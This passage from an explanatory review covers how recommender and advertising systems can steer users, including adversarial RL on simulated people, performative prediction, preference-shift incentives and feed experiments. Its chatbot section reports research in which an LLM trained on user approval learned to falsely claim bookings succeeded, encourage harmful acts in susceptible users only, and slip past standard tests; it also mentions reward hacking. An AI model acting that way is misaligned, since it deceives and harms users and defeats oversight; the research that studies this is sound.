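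Uplift in retention is an imperfect measure of an offer's value to a company, because some customers are worth more than others and offers cost money. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* therefore ranked customers by the extra profit an offer would bring. In two field experiments, this made campaigns significantly more profitable than competing models did.

### Training an adversary on simulated people

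The targeting studies each concern a single campaign, but in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a policy to steer people through a series of choices.

The researchers first trained a neural network, called the learner model, on records of people playing a simple game. Like a large behaviour model, it takes a player's history and gives a probability for each possible next action, but it has no more than ten internal units. They then froze the learner model and used reinforcement learning to train a second model, the adversary, against it. The adversary controlled part of the game, such as which choices earned a reward, and its own reward was highest when the simulated players did what the researchers had specified. Finally, the researchers tested the adversary on real people recruited online.

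| Game | People in the training data | People tested | Adversary's goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a square | 484 | 157 | Make players prefer one square | They chose it 70% of the time |
| Pressing a key | 770 | 139 | Cause mistakes | 11.7 mistakes on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Investing | 232 | 209 | Earn as much as possible | Earned more than a partner that acted at random |
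| Investing | 232 | 155 | Equalise earnings | Left a smaller gap than a partner that acted at random |

In the squares game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and won a cent whenever the square they chose paid. The adversary set which squares would pay before each choice, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. It typically began by rewarding the target square. Once a player had settled on that square, it assigned the other square's rewards to rounds in which the player was unlikely to choose it, so the player rarely saw them. Some players tried the other square, won nothing and went straight back to the target. The adversary then placed a reward on the square they had just left.

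These tactics depended on how people in particular learn. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard formula in which a player keeps a running estimate of each option's reward. That adversary got simulated people to choose the target only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the adversary trained on human data.

The adversary was much more limited in the key-pressing game. Players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only choose the order of the shapes, and it received no information about how the player was doing. It put more of the rare shapes late in the game, when people were more likely to make mistakes.

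In the investing game, the person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could hand some or all of them to the adversary. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to give back. The version that maximised its own earnings returned a lot at first, which encouraged larger investments, then cut its repayments and gave back nothing in the last round. This strategy only makes sense over several rounds. The same method can also serve a more benign purpose, as in the version whose goal was equal earnings.

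The squares game came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) launched in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* to test whether mathematical models are more effective than psychological principles for influencing people. Academic teams designed reward schedules to push players towards one option as strongly as possible. Some teams relied on principles, such as the power of first impressions, and others on models that predict each choice from the results so far. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, found that the model-based approach was the most effective.

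The adversary experiment lacked this comparison. Its baseline, choosing each square half the time, was easy to beat, since a thoughtful person with no model might also have pushed players well above 50%. In the competition, the models had to beat people who were trying to steer players without a model.

Neither study gives a good estimate of how far a company could steer its customers. The players had no reason to care which square they chose, they could earn only a cent at a time, and they couldn't take their business elsewhere. A shop has to work against Dana's budget, habits and friends, and rival shops can send her emails too. But a large service has years of history on each user and can keep learning from live responses, which the adversary couldn't do.

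The target share also fell from 76% with simulated players to 70% with human players. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those in the training data. They also warn that an adversary can push a learner model into situations that its training data never covered, where its predictions are poor. Everyday life has many more such situations.

In other experiments, closer to ordinary decisions, researchers modelled how people combine an AI system's recommendation with its explanation, then used the model to alter the explanations and steer the decision. People were easy to influence this way and often noticed nothing odd about the explanations. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues rebuilt the learner model with only four internal units to analyse how such an adversary works, and proposed a way to detect covert steering in a schedule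 of rewards.

### Rewards in working systems

Kuaishou has used reinforcement learning on its main video feeds, which have 400 million daily users. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes the system, which, like YouTube's PLUM, generates codes for videos. OneRec first learns to predict what people watch next. With that training alone, exposure bias would make it largely reproduce the choices of Kuaishou's older recommender. Reinforcement learning lets it try videos that the older system wouldn't have picked.

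The reward comes from a separate network, which gives each pairing of a user and a video a "P-Score". This network learns from many kinds of response at once, including clicks, long views and likes, and engineers set how much each kind counts. For a sample of users, OneRec generates 512 candidate videos each. The P-Score of each candidate, r, becomes an "advantage":

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

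If four candidates score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Training makes the last video more likely and the others less likely.

Each reward in this formula is for a single video. The formula doesn't add up a user's rewards over a week, so OneRec doesn't maximise the long-run total J(π), even though it uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Kuaishou's staff consider longer-term effects by judging new versions partly on time spent in the app and a seven-day measure of use.

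The report describes how hard it was to choose a reward. In one set of tests, the only reward was the predicted probability that the user would view the video. Reinforcement learning increased the model's lead over the old system in time spent in the app from 1.11% to 1.49%. But it also widened the drop in the number of videos watched, from 12.75% below the old system to 15.06% below. With the P-Score as the reward, time in the main app rose by 0.26% and the number of videos watched by 0.17%, compared with OneRec without that reward.

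Kuaishou's engineers also found "slight reward hacking", in which a model earns a higher reward without achieving what the reward was supposed to measure. Training on videos from OneRec's latest version, rather than from its original, pre-trained version, raised the predicted viewing probability by 5.6% but time in the app by only 0.04%. In another case, reinforcement learning left more than half of the generated codes matching no video, until the engineers added a reward for valid codes.

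OneRec also tended to show more videos from content farms, which repost and recut existing clips. The engineers reduced the reward for such videos whenever their share exceeded a chosen limit, which cut the videos' exposure by 9.59% and left watch time stable. A company could use the same adjustment to promote or suppress any category of video it can label, and most users would have no way of noticing.

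In a week-long test on 5% of traffic, the full system increased time in the app by 0.54% on Kuaishou and 1.24% on its lighter version, Kuaishou Lite. In the full system, the reward network also made the final selection from OneRec's candidates. Without that step, OneRec roughly matched the old system on time in the app, and users gave fewer likes. Kuaishou called its reward design "very rudimentary". It published a report on a second version in August 2025. A year later, researchers were still working on rewards for this kind of recommender, as in *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026).

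Meta has used clicks to train a model that writes adverts. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, an LLM that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. The researchers collected past adverts that had run with several texts but the same picture and targeting. In effect, thousands of Facebook users had rated each of these texts by clicking or not clicking. A reward model learned to give the higher score to whichever text had drawn clicks from a larger share of viewers. AdLlama was then trained to write texts that scored well, with penalties for writing at length or straying too far from its original style.

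From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an earlier model that imitated good adverts. The click rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the other model, a relative gain of 6.7%. The 95% confidence interval for that gain is wide, from about 0.7% to 13%.

The better wording may not account for all of the gain. Advertisers chose which suggestions to use, and those with AdLlama created an average of 19.9 ad versions, compared with 16.8 for those without it. Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best, so having more to choose from may also have helped. The researchers measured clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone bought more.

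AdLlama writes for an advert's whole audience, and other Meta systems decide who sees which version. It also learned from one batch of old data. Jiang and colleagues suggest repeating the training with the results of AdLlama's own adverts, which would let it try new styles and learn which ones work. They mention personalised email campaigns as another use. A model could then tune the wording of Dana's reminder email based on the clicks of earlier recipients.

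### Moving people to where prediction is easy

So far, the prediction and the intervention have been separate steps, but sometimes publishing or acting on a prediction is itself the intervention. If a navigation app forecasts that a road will be clear, drivers may take it and cause a jam. Researchers call this performative prediction, meaning prediction that alters the outcome it predicts.

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) explains that a company can make its predictions more accurate either by learning what people are going to do or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

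An imaginary video app predicts whether viewers will choose comedy or news tonight and fills the feed with whatever it predicts. With the current mixed feed, 55% choose comedy. If the feed were all comedy, 70% would watch comedy. If it were all news, 90% would watch news, because alarming headlines are hard to turn away from.

| Prediction for everyone | Error on existing data | Change caused by the new feed | Error after launch |
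|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 45% | −15 points | 30% |
| News | 55% | −45 points | 10% |

A company that learns from existing data will predict comedy, while one that accounts for its own influence on viewers will predict news. The second company will be right far more often, even though fewer than half of its viewers were choosing news before. An outsider couldn't tell from the 90% accuracy alone whether the app had predicted what viewers already tended to watch or changed what they watched.

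In symbols, let θ be the new predictor and φ the one in use when the company collected its data. Write R(φ, θ) for θ's average error on the behaviour that φ produced. After launch, θ's error is

R(θ, θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)].

The three terms correspond to the table's columns of numbers, starting with the last. Ordinary training reduces R(φ, θ) but does not account for the effect of steering, which is the expression in brackets.

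Hardt and colleagues note that the distinction applies equally to other goals, such as revenue. They also count A/B testing as a form of optimising that includes the company's own influence. By this definition, a service that launches whichever version keeps people watching longest is already steering them, even if no one there thinks of it that way and the model was trained only to predict.

How much a company can gain by steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt and colleagues call this its performative power, P:

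P = max over f of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

z(u) is what user u does now, z_f(u) is what the same user would do if the company took action f, and "dist" measures the difference. In the video example, z is 1 for a viewer who watches news and 0 for anyone else. The all-news feed raises the news audience from 45% to 90%, so at least 45 in every 100 viewers change what they watch, and P is at least 0.45. *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out that the definition can also cover other kinds of influence, such as the effect of a ranking change on the wellbeing of people who make videos.

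Hardt and colleagues prove that a company that only learns has an error at most 4LP above the lowest it could achieve by steering, where L measures how sharply the error responds to changes in behaviour. If P is close to zero, steering would reduce the error very little.

The paper then examines what affects P in a simple model of a market, in which people such as video makers change what they do to get a favourable decision from an algorithm. A company has the most power when it is a monopoly and can tailor its decisions to each person. Its power shrinks as the alternatives improve, because people will put up with only so much before they leave. With two companies offering perfect substitutes, each one's power can fall to zero. If all the companies in a market acted together, they would regain the power of a monopoly. Real services are rarely perfect substitutes, partly because a rival doesn't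 have the user's history. The model also assumes people respond rationally, which leaves out habit and impulse.

An investigator can put a lower limit on P, the company's power over what people choose, without knowing how its algorithm works. Suppose that swapping the top two results makes people 10 percentage points less likely to choose the item that used to be first. The company could make that swap for everyone, so P is at least 0.10, as long as one person's results don't affect another's choices. Researchers have measured such position effects in search advertising, using experiments and natural breaks in how a site orders its results.

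## Whether such a model would learn to change its users

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that recommender systems already change what people want, although nobody designed them to. The argument appears in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a statement to the US Senate, Russell again described recommenders that "gradually modify people's preferences and personalities" and so turn them into more predictable consumers of content. The argument has four premises:

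1. The system's objective counts what users do later, not just how they respond to the next item.
2. What the system shows people can change what they want.
3. Some people score higher on the objective after they have changed.
4. The training process can find out which recommendations cause those changes.

If all four are true, training will favour recommendations that change people in profitable ways, even if everyone at the company only wanted more clicks. A change in what people want, caused by the system that serves them, is called a preference shift.

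### Why a pure predictor has nothing to gain

The first premise is false for the simplest large behaviour models. By the time such a model trains on Dana's log, Dana has already closed the app. The model's outputs can't change that, so it can lower its loss only by predicting better.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) defines a predictive model partly as one that gives the best available prediction at each step, even when a different early output would make later predictions easier. This is an assumption, and whether training produces such a model is a separate question.

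A model with no incentive to change people can still change them. If a shop fills its pages with the products a model predicts customers will buy, customers see a narrower range, and their tastes may narrow too. Retraining then fits the model to the changed customers. But retraining alone doesn't compare different ways of changing customers and keep the most profitable one.

Companies often add steps that do make such comparisons. Kuaishou's staff, for example, judge new versions of OneRec partly by a seven-day measure of use, which includes users' later behaviour.

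### How selection brings the incentive back

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how a change in training can lead a system to change its users. They call an incentive "hidden" if changing the users would improve the system's score but training doesn't lead the system to do it, and "revealed" if training does.

They tested this with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

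| Reward this round | Defected last round | Cooperated last round |
|---|---|---|
| Defect now | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Cooperate now | −1 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's by 1. A learner that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per round, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. The researchers trained learners to maximise only the current round's reward, so the learners should have defected, and with ordinary training they did.

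The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners in large populations now often cooperated, although the rewards had not changed. A learner that happened to cooperate began its next round in a better position, so it tended to score higher and be copied. More frequent comparisons also made cooperation more common.

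Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without selection, using Q-learning that was again set to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it credited its current cooperation with rewards that came from its earlier cooperation. A recommender that learns from logs of its own past recommendations could make a similar mistake.

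The team also simulated a news service in which showing readers an article made them more interested in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. When the team selected among 20 recommenders every ten steps, accuracy rose faster, readers' interests changed faster and further, and the makeup of the audience changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the finding is only that selection increased it. The increase appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

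A company that launches whichever version does best in live tests is running a slower form of this selection. If each version keeps the same users throughout a two-week test, its results will include any profit from changing those users within the two weeks, but not from changes that take a year. Companies also compare far fewer versions, so the selection pressure is probably much weaker than in the simulation.

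Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive through "context swapping", which moved each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step so that another learner received the benefits of its actions. A company could do something similar by frequently reassigning users among the versions it is testing. Context swapping greatly reduced the problem in the simple games but failed in the news simulation.

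### Whether changed users are worth more

There is plenty of evidence that preferences can change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in psychology and economics, including the finding that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak. This doesn't establish that a feed can move people in a direction that suits its owner. Only experiments on real feeds can test that.

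The premise that changed users score higher is less certain. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons to believe it. A service may have more content for some tastes than for others, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. Russell adds that people with extreme political views click more predictably.

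A service that wants clicks benefits from a higher chance of a click on the best item available, not from predictability itself, since a person who never clicks is perfectly predictable. Suppose a news app shows one story at a time, and a reader with broad interests clicks on 30% of stories, whatever the topic. If the app turns this reader into a football fan who clicks on 60% of football stories and 5% of the rest, it can get twice as many clicks by showing only football, as long as it has enough football stories and the reader doesn't get bored. On another service, a person with broad tastes might be worth more, so the most profitable change is not necessarily towards extremes.

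People can also click more without their tastes changing. If an app shows someone a woodworking channel, they may watch it every week because they always liked woodworking and now know where to find it. The log of what they watched would look the same if the app had changed their taste.

Even if a system would be rewarded for changing people, it may not learn to do so. The effect of one post on what someone wants next month is likely to be small, and hundreds of other posts could have caused the same change. Matching recommendations to people's current tastes brings larger and quicker gains. A big service can reduce the noise by averaging over millions of users, but it still has to work out which recommendations had an effect.

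### Tests on simulated users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a simulation in which a recommender could get more clicks by changing its users. The recommender chose among left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources 30 times in a row and earned a point per click. A "strong left" user had a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing source and a 0.1 probability for each of the others. Showing left- or right-leaning users a post from the opposing side made them more likely to click on their own side's posts later, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. The researchers based this rule loosely on studies of polarisation on social media.

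This rewards showing the strong-left user some right-wing posts first. Showing only left-wing posts would produce 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. If eight right-wing posts were enough to raise the probability to its maximum of 0.75, starting with those eight would produce an average of 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks.

The researchers trained a recommender with Q-learning on five types of user. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked, showed them mostly right-wing posts in the second quarter, and then switched to left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, posts that matched their tastes. It also used the three-stage strategy on types of user that weren't in its training.

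Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering". By their definition, a recommender exploits tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make from the same training in a world where recommendations couldn't change anyone. The definition doesn't depend on what the system intends, but nobody can run the comparison on real users.

A much simpler recommender got about as many clicks. It chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly settled on tampering even though a less harmful policy was nearly as good. The result also means the gain from deliberate tampering was small, even in a setting built to reward it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the random posts would have polarised some users by accident.

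Carroll and colleagues tested whether a company could forecast preference shifts before launching a recommender and train the recommender to avoid them. They simulated users whose tastes moved towards whatever they expected to see more of. Users with particular tastes chose less randomly, which made them easier to serve.

The researchers trained a transformer on 7,500 histories of what these users had seen and chosen. It was in effect a small behaviour model, with an added rule that linked choices to underlying preferences. This let the researchers run a new recommender on simulated copies of the users and estimate how the users' preferences would change.

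The researchers decided which changes were acceptable by scoring each recommender's choices against the user's preferences at the time, the user's original preferences, and the "natural" preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. The penalised recommenders trained on the sum of the three scores.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
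|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning got the most engagement (the first column of scores) by pushing users' tastes into a narrow range. Its choices scored slightly below zero when judged by users' original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a fall of about 30% that Carroll and colleagues call "slight". A company that treats a 0.54% rise in time spent as a success would be unlikely to accept that loss voluntarily.

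The recommenders in the table trained on the true simulated users, which a real company couldn't do without experimenting on its customers. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the behaviour model in place of the users. It ranked the recommenders correctly but greatly overestimated the total for the harmful one, unpenalised reinforcement learning, at 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised version was 15.15, close to the true 15.52. An audit that relied on such a model might therefore underestimate the harm from the recommenders that change people most.

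These simulations support Russell's fourth premise, because ordinary training methods produced systems that changed users without being programmed to. They can't support the second and third, because the researchers wrote those into the simulated users. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would manipulate preferences. The simulations also made it easy to learn how to change users. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender had three options and 30 steps, while a real feed has millions of options and users who are also influenced by friends, work and the news.

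### Chatbots that target susceptible users

The same problem can arise when developers train a chatbot on users' approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small LLM that already had safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other LLMs. They then trained it towards conversations that earned a thumbs up and away from those that earned a thumbs down, and repeated the process with the new version.

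Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets, because they disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the failure. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted approval for them.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that they would approve of harmful encouragement. The others rewarded good advice. The chatbot learned to identify the susceptible users from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them, even when the descriptions didn't say outright that these users were gullible.

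Harm concentrated on so few users is hard to detect. If a chatbot gave harmful replies in 90% of conversations with 2% of its users, only 1.8% of all conversations would be harmful. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot that targeted the 2% scored no worse than the original model.

Adding ordinary safety examples improved the chatbot's test scores but did little to fix the problem, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also used another LLM, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking if they really wanted to go in such bad weather.

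In most of these cases the chatbot exploited users' existing preferences rather than changing them. One set of conversations came closer to Russell's argument. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the chatbot's later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead. The researchers acknowledge that this set-up was unrealistic.

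None of the users were real, and the researchers decided which ones would reward bad behaviour. They argue that their results matter if even a small minority of real people would respond similarly. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which LLMs trained on human feedback learned to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

The chatbots learned tricks that worked within one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried to train over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and the chatbots were not noticeably more harmful. With these methods, quick manipulation was much easier to learn than a long effort to change someone. The researchers expect this barrier to weaken as training methods improve.

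### Which version of a person should judge

Even a company that sincerely wants to serve its users' preferences and has perfect information about them has to decide which preferences count if its own system can change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a man called Bob, who can be in one of two states.

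Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories, and seeing one is worth −100 to him. But seeing one also turns him into a believer, and to a believer each further theory is worth +100. If the system stops showing them, he goes back to his original state. Take a day without conspiracy theories to be worth 0 to either Bob. Over four days, the two obvious policies score as follows:

| Policy | Each day judged by Bob as he is that day | All days judged by the original Bob | All days judged by Bob at the end |
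|---|---|---|---|
| Never show conspiracy theories | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Show one every day | −100 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 200 | −400 | +400 |

A recommender that adds up clicks as they happen uses something like the second column, and by that standard the best policy is to convert Bob. Conversion looks even better by the final Bob's standard, and only the original Bob's standard rules it out.

The mathematics alone can't determine which changes are legitimate. In the example above, it may seem obvious that the original Bob should decide. But if the system were a fitness app, and Bob hated running until he tried it and then loved it, many people would side with the later Bob, even though the numbers could be exactly the same.

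Always deferring to the person's original preferences causes other problems. If Bob is already a believer when he signs up, the system will keep him one, even if he later has doubts. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there even though he is miserable.

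Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards and find a fault in each:

| What the system should maximise | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, judged at that moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction judged by the person's final preferences | Rewards any change that makes the person approve in the end |
| Satisfaction judged by the person's original preferences | Can lock people in, or make them miserable like Derek |
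| Satisfaction judged by the preferences people would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on those preferences |
| Satisfaction at each moment, without altering how preferences would naturally develop | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| Satisfaction with the next item only | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less useful |
| Satisfaction judged by one chosen set of preferences | Somebody has to choose the set |
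| Results that every version of the person rates at least as highly as doing nothing | In Bob's case, allows only doing nothing |

Looking less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem either. It works in Bob's case, where conversion brings no benefit until the third day. But clickbait brings an immediate reward and loses the service its users' trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

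They also prove a result that supports part of Russell's argument, for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a change that can't be undone. If the changed person yields a higher average reward than the unchanged person ever could, then over a long enough period every optimal policy will make the change. For example, suppose that changing a user loses ten clicks and then raises daily clicks from 0.5 to 0.6. The increase makes up for the loss after 100 days, and from then on the change yields a net gain. The proof concerns optimal policies, so it doesn't show that a real training process would find one.

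Carroll and colleagues suspect that no standard can settle every case, but they point out that people usually manage to help each other acceptably without one. Kanwal and Tran propose setting rules for how preferences may change, instead of choosing which preferences to satisfy. For instance, a change should be one that the person endorses on reflection and that doesn't result from manipulation. Such rules would treat Bob's running differently from his conspiracy theories, but someone would still have to decide what counts as reflection and manipulation.

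### Removing the reward for changing people

A company might avoid some of these judgements by making sure that its system earns no reward from changing users. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to do this. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to harm it deliberately, as with political beliefs. The method rewards the system for the effects of its actions, except those that come about by changing something delicate.

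Let a be the recommendation, U the total number of clicks, and Z(a) the user's preferences after a. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises

E[U(a, Z(a))],

while the path-specific version maximises

E[U(a, Z(ā))],

where ā is a default action, such as a random recommendation. In other words, it scores each recommendation as if the user's preferences had developed as they would have done under the default.

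Take Kasirzadeh and Evans's strong-left user, and suppose that there are two posts to choose and that a single right-wing post raises the chance of a click on the next left-wing post from 0.4 to 0.75. If the default leaves the user's preferences alone, the scores are:

| Posts | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then left | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80 |
| Right, then left | 0.1 + 0.75 = 0.85 | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.50 |

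The ordinary system polarises the user, and the path-specific one doesn't, because it gets no credit for the extra clicks that polarisation would bring.

The method doesn't try to keep people as they are. If a user moves to the left for some other reason, the system can respond by showing more left-wing posts. A simpler proposal is to learn a model of each user's preferences, freeze it, and reward the system for satisfying the preferences it recorded. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that this would serve people badly when their tastes changed naturally. For example, someone who had developed an interest in politics would still be shown very little political content.

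Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in Krueger's news simulation. Readers' interests drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. They still drifted because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them. Removing the incentive to change people helps only if they are "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. If the stories that best match someone's current views also happen to radicalise them, a system that only matches stories to views will radicalise them even though it isn't rewarded for doing so.

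The method also needs information that experiments can't provide. To calculate a path-specific score more than one step ahead, a company must know how users would respond if they had seen one set of posts but had the preferences of people who had seen another, and no real person is ever in that position. The company would have to estimate these responses with a model of how preferences change. Carroll's simulations suggest that such a model can be especially misleading for the systems that change people most.

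## What experiments show about steering people

In simulations, programmers decide how much users change. Some people who worry about AI safety believe that real users are also very easy to influence, and that the means to do it may have existed for ten years. They argue that a large social media company records how millions of people respond to different combinations of posts, including how fast they scroll past each one. The company can try out combinations, keep the ones that shift people's thinking in a chosen direction, and repeat this without knowing why they work. The brain presumably has weaknesses that nobody has noticed. One suggested example is that people avoid an idea if everyone they see promoting it looks ridiculous. The proponents argue that anyone who found such methods would keep them secret, so the burden of proof is on those who think people's minds are safe.

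Part of this argument is sound. Companies run trial and error on enormous numbers of people, and Meta credits its newer models with raising advertising conversions by a few per cent. In the laboratory, a trained adversary got players to choose its target square 70% of the time. But most people don't care much which square they pick or which brand of socks they buy, and the argument depends on large shifts in what they believe and want. The appeal to secrecy doesn't show that such shifts happen, because there would be just as little evidence if the methods didn't exist. The possibility may still justify precautions without proof, but measuring how strong the steering is requires experiments on real people.

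### Changing what a feed shows

In the best-known early experiment, Facebook hid some of the positive or negative posts in the feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012, without their knowledge. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words in their own, but the difference was only about one word in a thousand. The study measured what people wrote, which may differ from how they felt.

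Researchers usually report such effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another. If people's answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 SD moves someone from the middle to above 54% of the others. Facebook's largest effect was 0.02 SD.

Academics and Meta staff tried bigger changes around the 2020 US election. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, describe a three-month experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. Facebook showed one group less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such content made up 36% of what they saw, compared with 54% in the control group. The researchers found no measurable change in any of eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims.

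That result rules out shifts of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but Nyhan and colleagues might have missed a shift of 0.03. Political content also made up only about 7% of what the median user saw, which limits how much changing the feed could affect users' politics.

A companion experiment moved Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithm's feed to one that showed the newest posts first. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, these users spent much less time on the apps and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change either.

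One possible explanation is that the algorithm had already changed people's views. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in the summer of 2023 by randomly assigning 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

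Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists. People kept following these accounts after they left the algorithmic feed, so the algorithm's influence could continue. This explanation fits the data, but the two groups also differed from the start. The algorithmic feed was X's default, and only 24% of participants were using the chronological feed. Those participants may respond to an algorithm differently from everyone else.

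Neither switch changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other party. The University of St.Gallen suggests that such loyalties may take much longer than a few weeks to shift, while opinions about the news are easier to change.

Altering how many hostile posts people saw did change how they felt about the other party. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users before the 2024 election. After three days with no changes, a browser extension began reordering their feeds. It used an LLM to find posts that expressed contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, then moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others.

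Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group. Those who saw more, only about 11 extra a day, ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, so people can be steered this way without knowing it. The estimates are imprecise, and the true warming could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The posts also affected anger and sadness while people were scrolling, but Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in emotions in the survey afterwards.

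A longer experiment produced a similar shift. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ways to rank posts on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months around the same election. For example, one added news from reliable sources, and another promoted thoughtful posts and demoted insults and outrage. On average, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, and the study's wider index of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap narrowed partly because people felt less warmly about their own party. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

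Stray and colleagues could change feeds only in a desktop browser, and people mostly use social media on their phones, so the same rankings might have a larger effect if a platform adopted them. The rankings only slightly changed how long people spent on the platforms. People spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X.

### What people click on and what they want

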